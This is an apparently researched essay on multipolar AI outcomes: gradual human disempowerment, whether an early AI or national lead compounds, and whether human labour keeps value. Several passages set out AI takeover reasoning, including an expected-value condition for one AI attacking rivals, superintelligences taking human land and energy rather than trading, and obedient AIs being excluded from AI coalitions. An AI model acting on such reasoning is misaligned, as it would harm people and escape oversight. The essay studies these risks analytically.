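Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios describes what happens to people who live on their wages. If an AI worker costs £1 an hour to run and earns £20, its owner will make copies until competition brings the wage down to about £1. A person who needs £3 an hour to eat can't live on that. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own shares and land, and those who did could become very rich, though they would depend on governments to protect their property.

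Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and firms could stop serving people even if no AI ever tried to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. Firms serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because firms need workers. If machines do the work, people stop earning wages, and firms soon have less reason to make what people want.

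States have also needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of public education and political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If a government got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used machines to watch and police its citizens, it would lose little by ignoring those citizens. Olson's self-interested ruler would close the schools if education no longer raised output.

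Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that live mainly on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and defend its borders, and there is no example yet of a government that doesn't need its people at all.

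The state could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax. The policy might still be worth having, but people would need some other leverage over the government to keep it in place.

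People can lose influence even as they get richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. People would be five times as rich but would have little say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. But if AI companies wanted the same land and energy as people and drove up the prices of both twentyfold, people could afford only a quarter as much of either as before. Kulveit and colleagues use the term absolute disempowerment for when people struggle to meet even their basic needs in a rich economy.

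Nobody has to plan any of this, so people may not see a clear moment to resist. But a gradual change also gives them more time to respond, and for most of that time they would still have votes and valuable skills. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while some essential jobs still needed people, the people doing them would keep much of their bargaining power.

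### How many superintelligences to expect, and which number is safer

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a single winner may be likely but people should try to prevent one. In their model of attack and defence times, the first AI is certain to win if attacks take less time to prepare than defences, or if its head start is longer than the time an attack takes. In their example, someone who expects head starts of months, and attacks and defences that take days, would put the chance that one AI ends up alone at 92 percent or more.

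An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. If *p* is its chance of success, it attacks when

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

where *V* is the value of winning, *F* the value of failing and *N* the value of leaving its rival alone. Suppose *V* is 100 and *N* is 40. If a failed attack still leaves the AI with 30, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 14 percent. If failure leaves it with nothing, it needs a chance above 40 percent.

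More rivals make an attack less attractive. An AI with a 90 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals has only a 35 percent chance of beating all ten, if the outcomes are independent. An AI that doesn't know whether it was first also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. The philosophers therefore favour better defences, heavier penalties for failed attacks, and keeping AIs uncertain about one another's abilities. They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, because that would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems.

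One argument for preferring many powers is that some of the AIs may be on humanity's side. If each of twenty AIs has an independent one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. But developers use similar data and methods, so their AIs may all share human values or all fail to. If all twenty had to turn out alike, the chance would be 10 percent, the same as for a single AI.

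One friendly AI could greatly improve the outcome for people if the powers bargained instead of fighting. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences leave people out of their settlement because none of them cares about people. If one did, and it got an equal share, it could spend up to a twentieth of everything on human welfare, which could be far more than people own today.

However, the friendly AI would have to be able to join the settlement. Dai points out in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't. An obedient AI might therefore be left out along with the people it obeys. An AI that cared about people for its own reasons could take part, but its makers would have to get its values right before giving up the power to correct them.

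## Whether an early lead grows or fades

The number of powers left after an AI takeoff depends partly on whether the first one's lead grows or fades. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to extend a small lead until nobody can catch up, while Hanson expects leaks between competitors to shrink it. Both effects could be real, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. Recent work on this question draws on growth economics and mostly treats countries or blocs of countries as the competitors.

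### When bigger economies grow faster

Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays that way. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that AI could end this pattern. An economy today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If machines could do all mental and physical work, an economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce the output to build still more. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson notes, however, that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much.

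He describes each country's output with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Let *k* be 0.01, and let two countries start at 8 and 1. They first grow at 8 percent and 1 percent a year. After ten years their outputs are 40 and 1.11, and the ratio between them has risen from 8 to 36. After twelve years it is 176. The formula gives the larger country infinite output at twelve and a half years, so it must stop applying before then.

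The same thing happens if the leader's advantage in years stays fixed while growth speeds up. At 3 percent growth, a country whose output is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

A country that grew this way could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. But the formula assumes that each country grows only from its own resources, when in fact countries trade with each other.

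### What trade changes

If countries trade freely with one another, their combined output determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while all other countries traded with one another, the two sides would start with outputs of 25 and 75. With *k* at 0.001, they would produce 33 and 300 after ten years, and the American share would fall from 25 percent to 10. Davidson concludes that only a country or bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow the rest.

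He thinks one country might pass that mark by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72 percent of the world's output. The same increase would give China about two thirds. The comparison is generous to his view, because Britain took four centuries and started from a very small share. A bloc could get there sooner, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 percent of world output.

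A bare majority, however, would bring little advantage for a long time. By Davidson's formula, a bloc that starts with 50.5 percent reaches 90 percent only after its output has grown about 400-fold. A country that starts with 72 percent gets there after growing about fivefold. If growth slows well before a 400-fold increase, the bloc will have gained little from cutting off everyone else.

Cutting off trade would also reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing chips, the United States would have to repeat years of engineering work. Davidson replies that a break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that let its lead keep growing. If its output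 were doubling every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss.

That reply holds only if both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output, and the break cuts its output to a sixth but everyone else's only to a half. Its share drops to 33 percent, and the others can now outgrow it. The leader therefore needs the right suppliers on its side as well as a majority of world output, so an alliance that includes the chip industry is a more plausible leader than a country acting alone.

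Davidson also considers whether a bloc with 51 percent of the world economy might hold back from outgrowing the other 49 percent for fear of setting a precedent. Once it had done so, just over half of its members could do the same to the rest. Hanson's conspirators hold back from robbing others out of a similar fear.

He finds two replies especially convincing. A bloc that shares an ideology, such as democracy, may not expect an equally strong ideology to divide it later. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop any part from breaking away. The second reply works for a government that can tax and police its largest firms, but it would work less well if a few of those firms owned most of the machines that the country's wealth depended on.

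### Whether followers can copy fast enough

A follower doesn't have to discover what the leader has already discovered. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

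To prevent such copying, a government would have to forbid many sales that its own firms want to make. When an American firm sells advanced robots to a German one, German engineers learn something about making them. The seller loses little from that, so it sells anyway. If the American government blocks the sale, the United States becomes poorer but may end up with a larger share of future output.

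Another reason Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread is that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI would be most valuable when combined with them. For example, it could instruct workers in a German factory on how to build better robots, which would stay in Germany and build the next generation there. German firms might keep most of the profit if several American AI companies competed for the work, but if only one company could do it, that company might keep most of the profit instead.

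He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group might seize the government and use obedient AIs to control the economy. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

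Kokotajlo thinks followers will copy too slowly even without such an effort. In 2019 he guessed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. One reader objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough. But if the guess is roughly right and AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years could be enough for dominance. Leads of that length are common, so a single power could emerge even from a gradual takeoff.

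The argument works only if copying speeds up less than invention. Suppose that in the industrial era rivals needed five years to copy the leader, and dominance required a lead of 30 years. If invention and copying both become ten times faster, rivals catch up in six months while dominance requires a lead of three years, so the leader is no closer to dominance than before. If invention becomes ten times faster but copying still takes five years, the leader reaches dominance two years before rivals can catch up.

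Kokotajlo expected something like the second case because spies and leakers would still be human. In his simple model, every project can use all published discoveries and its own secret ones. The project with the most secret discoveries is therefore ahead, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total.

Christiano objected that a project which sells its technology can use the income to develop more, so one that hoards its technology falls behind. Kokotajlo partly conceded this, saying that in a rapidly growing economy, investors who could afford to fund a secret project one year might be relatively poor the next. He suggested a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for the project.

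He later decided that his original argument contained a serious mistake and that a takeoff spread over many projects makes dominance less likely. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* keeps the conjecture that as technology speeds up, the lead needed for dominance shrinks proportionally. It also stresses that a project with such a lead might be too cautious or too ethical to use it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson took up the question again in 2025. Kokotajlo argued that German engineers who took apart an American robot would still work at human speed, and that their copy would be obsolete by the time they finished it. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing because copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's might do research 100 times more slowly during the fastest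 period of progress. Davidson agreed that such a gap would be a far bigger advantage than the United States has had over China in the past 70 years.

But Davidson expects software improvements to run out eventually, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. They could still catch up if building factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry when software improvements ran out. Foreign-owned factories might not help their host countries either. Europeans built mines and railways across their colonies, but most of the gains went elsewhere. Davidson replies that Germany, unlike a colony, could tax the factories on its territory. Their disagreement is therefore about how soon software improvements will run out compared with how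 quickly robots can build more robots.

Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. On Earth, a leader with 90 percent of output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and others would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, others couldn't close the gap just by catching up in technology.

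A single company would find all this harder. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and that rivals will match its AI in nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AI reached human level, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He now thinks a company's chances are somewhat better, because it might start with more advanced AI than he assumed for that estimate. He still considers success unlikely, partly because the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in.

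His analysis leaves out military force. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. A country with 99 percent of world output might eventually find a way to disarm its rivals. Until it did, the world would be lopsided but still multipolar, and the rivals would have a reason to act before their weapons stopped protecting them.

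### Gaps that feed one another

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, includes diffusion in a model of two economic blocs. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can't catch up. Even a small lead is enough if the forces that widen it are stronger than those that close it.

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, some of which pays for more hardware. But imitation and catch-up investment tend to close each gap.

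Once the initial head start is over, the first two gaps change as follows, as long as there is enough hardware:

change in the technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

change in the deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. *β* and *ρ* measure how strongly each gap widens the other, while *a* and *d* measure how each gap affects its own growth. *a* is negative if technology spreads to the follower, but positive if better AI speeds up AI research by more than that spread helps the follower. Sytsma assumes *d* is always negative.

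If both are negative, neither kind of lead would last by itself, but the two together can still grow. This happens when *β* × *ρ* is greater than *a* × *d*, meaning that the gaps widen each other faster than diffusion and imitation close them. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps halve every seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, the gaps double every seven years, so a bloc with a twofold lead in both technology and deployment has a fourfold lead in each after seven years and a sixteenfold lead after fourteen.

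A hardware shortage at first holds the leader back, because it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and power, the shortage starts to help it, because the follower can't afford to keep up. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the right values for these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two blocs converged in about 20 percent of the runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year.

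| Head start | Capital adjusts quickly | Capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the lead was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 1.3 times the follower's. A longer head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged. It mainly made a growing lead reach an extreme size sooner.

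AI progress was self-reinforcing (*a* was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Of the 82 other runs that reached the gap, 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and they generally took longer.

These percentages depend on how Sytsma sampled *a*, so they are not forecasts. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the draws were positive, and within the ranges he used, a positive *a* always makes the lead grow. About 2,500 runs therefore had self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of them (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. About 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so did. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10 percent chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent, and someone who gave it a 90 percent chance would put it at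 about 70 percent.

The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on an assumption about diffusion. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap between the blocs. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much would remain, and the model can't be used to settle this because it assumes the fraction.

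The other ranges also make a growing lead more likely. There is no evidence on how strong *β* and *ρ* would be, so Sytsma lets each vary from 0 to 1. At the midpoints their product is 0.25, while the product of *a* and *d* can't exceed about 0.11 when both are negative. With typical draws, then, the lead grows unless a shortage of hardware prevents it.

The model treats the two blocs as separate economies with no explicit trade links beyond flows of capital, and it represents imitation only through fixed rates such as *a* and *d*. It leaves out Davidson's German factories, which use American AI and build robots at home, and suppliers like ASML that could refuse to sell. Sytsma acknowledges that trade could widen or narrow the gaps. He also notes that if imitation became stronger as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large but finite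 size.

He then tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader had five times its income. The stronger, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Its most forceful version prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing progress but only 11.5 percent of those with it. The milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in at most 19.3 percent of runs without self-reinforcing progress and 0.8 percent of those with it.

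Chip controls and similar measures act mainly on use and investment, so they do little once AI research itself is driving the lead. Even 11.5 percent may be optimistic, because Sytsma changes the numbers in the model without asking whether a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such controls on the leader.

### Gaps between developers in 2026

AI developers' leads have so far become shorter, whereas they should grow longer if AI research strongly favours whoever is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the typical model has kept it for about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

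The gap between the United States and China has also narrowed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports Stanford University's estimate that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead several times. American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 20 times China's disclosed total, though that total leaves out much state funding. If income turned into better AI as reliably as it does in Sytsma's model, this difference in spending should have produced a wider gap. However, a small difference in test scores can hide a larger difference in usefulness.

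Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show how quickly the best technology becomes available to everyone. The researcher Sebastian Raschka measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. According to his figures in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag grows between releases and shrinks when a better open model comes out. Earlier leading open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, with no clear trend. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

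Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks the models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI estimates about four months. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

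When progress speeds up, a constant time lag becomes a wider gap in capability, so followers have to copy faster to stay as close. They appear to be doing so for now, according to Mozilla's figures. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the open models' lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. For open models, task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates probably won't hold, because a follower that relies partly on copying has less to copy as it gets closer.

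A follower with access to a model may also be unable to use it widely. As Tom's Hardware notes, Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best open model overall. In Sytsma's terms, countries could have a small technology gap but large deployment and hardware gaps, and chip export controls affect the latter two.

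Followers may also lose some of their access. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones without permission, and in July 2026 the White House suggested it might respond with sanctions or a ban on American firms using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports this dispute and signs that developers are becoming less open. Developers now wait longer after announcing a model before letting people download it, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta used to release its leading models openly but has moved to a closed one. The short lags of 2026 therefore depend partly on choices that companies and governments could reverse.

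### What unreleased models hide

These comparisons cover only released models. Suppose one company is always six months ahead internally, but releases only models slightly better than its rival's latest. The public lead would switch with every release, even though the same company was always six months ahead. A company that needs customers has good reason not to hold back this much. But one that wanted its lead to grow would use its best AI for its own research first, and might sell only weaker versions.

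Lags measured from release dates can be too short for the same reason. If a company finished a closed model three months before releasing it, an open model that seemed 93 days behind would be about six months behind. Makers of open models also delay their releases, so the error could partly cancel.

Public rankings are therefore better evidence about how fast products spread than about whether *a* is positive. Whether *a* is positive depends on how much a developer's most advanced AI speeds up that developer's research, which outsiders can't observe directly. Frequent changes at the top of the rankings make a large, long-standing hidden lead less likely, because the company holding it would have had to give up customers repeatedly, but they don't rule out a lead that began a few months ago.

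Rivals would also have the best chance of stopping a lead while it is recent. In Sytsma's simulations with self-reinforcing progress, the most forceful denial policy prevented a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower began early, compared with 11.5 percent if it waited until the leader had five times its income. If the leader kept its best models secret, much of the time for an early response could pass before anyone else knew it was ahead.

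## Whether human work and property would be worth paying for

A power far ahead of everyone else may still want to buy things from them. The usual reason for expecting this is comparative advantage, which would leave people with something to sell however capable AI became. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on the proceeds, or that an AI would pay for something it could take.

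### Trade with a partner who is better at everything

The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is more efficient at both, but its lead is smaller in videos, so the person has a comparative advantage in making them. If she trades one video for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of the 20 it would need to make the video. Both save energy, so each has a self-interested reason to trade.

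This is reassuring only if four conditions hold. Neither side must be able to seize the other's energy. AI labour must be scarce, so that an AI that makes a video has to give up something else. Finding the person and agreeing a price must use less energy than the 10 joules the AI saves. And the person must be able to live on two hamburgers.

David Ricardo published the theory in 1817, with English cloth and Portuguese wine as his example, and could take most of this for granted. But he did not think the theory protected workers from machines, which he wrote might injure the labouring class and make part of the population redundant. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) opens by quoting this remark, then argues for a happier outcome.

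### The machine sets the wage

Ricardo's countries have a fixed number of workers, but anyone with chips and electricity can add more AI workers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this does to wages in the long run. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Let *α* be the computing needed to replicate an hour of someone's work, and let each unit of computing add *A* to the economy's output. An hour of her work frees *α* units of computing for other uses, so its value is

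wage = *A* × *α*

Nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work. She therefore earns the most by specialising in whichever of her skills takes the most computing to replicate.

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a surveyor's work for £2, and the surveyor offers to do it for £1.80. Her client saves 20p, and she earns £1.80 she would not otherwise have had. In a ten-hour day she makes £18. If food and a room cost £30 a day, she can't live on her wages, even though each trade benefits both sides.

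The ceiling can also fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs £200 to do by machine today would cost about £16 in a year and £1.25 in two. However, Epoch AI measured this on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Most jobs also involve equipment, supervision and responsibility for mistakes, and those costs will probably fall more slowly.

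Restrepo explains why people couldn't escape low wages by specialising in work that the economy needs in order to grow, such as producing energy or growing food. If only people did such work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would soon limit the growth of the whole economy. AIs would therefore have to do some of it too, and their costs would then set its price. In the hamburger example, an AI gives up four hamburgers to make a video, so in a world full of AIs a video would sell for four hamburgers. That is the best price the person could get, since all the gains from the trade go to her, but she would still have spent 10,000 joules to earn goods that an AI makes with 20. Better bargaining therefore wouldn't raise her wage.

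As computing grows, people's share of total income approaches zero, though this could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains therefore still perform far more operations than the computers do. If replicating a person took as much computing as the lower estimate for a brain, the world's computing would have to grow about eight-million-fold before labour's share fell to 1 percent. The share would fall to that level sooner if AI needed less computing than a brain to do the same work.

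### Rising wages before a collapse

Wages may give little warning of this. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. At first, automation raises wages because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which become more valuable since the economy needs all of them. Eventually there are too many workers for the tasks that remain, and wages fall.

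In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Their formula gives these wages, with 1 as the wage when machines do nothing:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 88% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

A worker would have lost 85 percent of her wage by the time machines could do 91 percent of the tasks, even though the trend would have looked encouraging when they could do 80 percent.

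More capital postpones the fall in wages. With 99 units of capital per unit of labour instead of 10, wages would not hit bottom until machines could do 99 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both rise indefinitely, at rates like those of the past century. When machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

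In a more recent model, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income can likewise survive as the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks towards zero, if capital grows fast enough or technology makes the remaining human work productive enough. Workers could therefore fare very differently in an economy that keeps approaching full automation than in one that reaches it.

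Restrepo proves that even in an economy that does get there, total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could earn more by producing things the old way. But the economy he compares against has no computing at all, so this floor may be well below what people earn now. In Korinek and Suh's table, the worker is exactly as well off after losing 85 percent of her wage as she would be if machines had never existed. Individual workers can also fall below the average. And a group that wants to live the old way needs fields, water and fuel, which it may have to buy in competition with AIs.

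### When land is scarce

Competition for such resources is the main reason why wages could fall below the cost of living. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land to a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *A* is technology, *L* is labour (human and artificial), *K* is capital and *W* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Investment can add AI workers and machines but not land. Suppose a tenth of all income goes to landowners, so *c* is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Output then grows about 500-fold. The wage is multiplied by 1,000 to the power of −0.1, which halves it, while the rent on an acre rises 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before.

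Better technology could easily make up for the halved wage, but in this formula it raises rents by the same proportion, so the wage measured in land does not change. People would need ways to grow food on far less land. Barnett expects innovation to hold wages up for many years, perhaps well after AI can do every job, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

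Without AI, starvation sets a lower limit on wages, because when workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages rise. AI removes that limit, so wages can fall to the cost of running an AI. That could be less than the cost of keeping a person alive, since a human body uses about 100 watts before it does any work. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Wages also fall in Korinek and Suh's model when a tenth of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals. Even in their gentlest scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour has lost its scarcity value after 25.

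### When the stronger side can take

All of this assumes that the AI respects people's property. In the hamburger example, it has a strong reason not to. If the person has a million joules a day and makes 100 videos with them, trading with her saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 more videos. Taking her energy would give it enough for 50,000. The forum post concludes that the AI should try to take it even if its chance of success is one in 50,000, but this leaves out the trade the AI would lose by failing. Counting the lost trade, the break-even chance of success is one in 1,000. If failure also brought a punishment equivalent to losing 10,000 videos, the break-even chance would be about 17 percent.

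The AI's *absolute* advantage creates the temptation. An AI only twice as efficient as the person would get 200 videos from her energy. The post suggests that rich countries seldom invade poor ones today partly because they are rarely better at everything by such a margin, and because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which war damages. An AI far better than people at everything would mostly want their land and natural resources.

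In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the hope that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. People might offer to pay for their sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to turn the Earth's sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than it could make from that sunlight itself. That seems very unlikely, given how inefficiently people use energy.

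This argument holds for an AI that cares nothing for people, but it has much less force for one that cares a little. Yudkowsky himself calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He replies that nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI even that much concern for people, and that the size of the solar system doesn't help solve it. The argument also assumes an AI that can already enclose the Sun. For an earlier AI, the Earth is nearly everything within reach, so such an AI has more to gain from taking it but would face a much harder fight.

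The phrase "both sides gain" causes some of the confusion. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another forum post, points out that Ricardo's theory measures the gain against self-sufficiency, since either country can refuse to trade and go on as before. If England had conquered Portugal, the ruler of both would still have wanted an efficient division of labour, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on the ruler.

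### Horses and ants

The history of horses is instructive about wages, though it is an imperfect guide, partly because horses could never refuse to work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one within about three years of the railway's arrival. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought far more goods to stations and horses carried them the last mile. Predictions of the end of the horse were wrong for most of a century, until the internal combustion engine replaced horses in both last-mile transport and ploughing.

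Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after tractors arrived, but they lost most of their jobs. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse should plough. Each acre it ploughs lets the tractor haul another 10 ton-miles. If that haulage brings in $1 and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer sells the horse. Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But stabling, vets and the farmer's own time probably did not get cheaper in the same way.

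Tabarrok's follow-up, *What about the horses*, argues that people differ from horses in important ways. Horses and engines competed in the same few jobs, and engines were better at all of them by about the same margin. AI is thousands of times better than people at some tasks and barely better at others, which leaves more room to specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, and they own the machines.

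Commenters on his post answered that an AI only has to be cheaper than a human in each job, even if its advantage is larger in some jobs than in others. They added that AIs are much easier to copy. One estimated that raising a new human worker takes about $300,000 and 20 years, while starting a new AI takes some 20 minutes. That seems right about wages in the long run, but the point about ownership is stronger because it concerns a difference in kind rather than degree.

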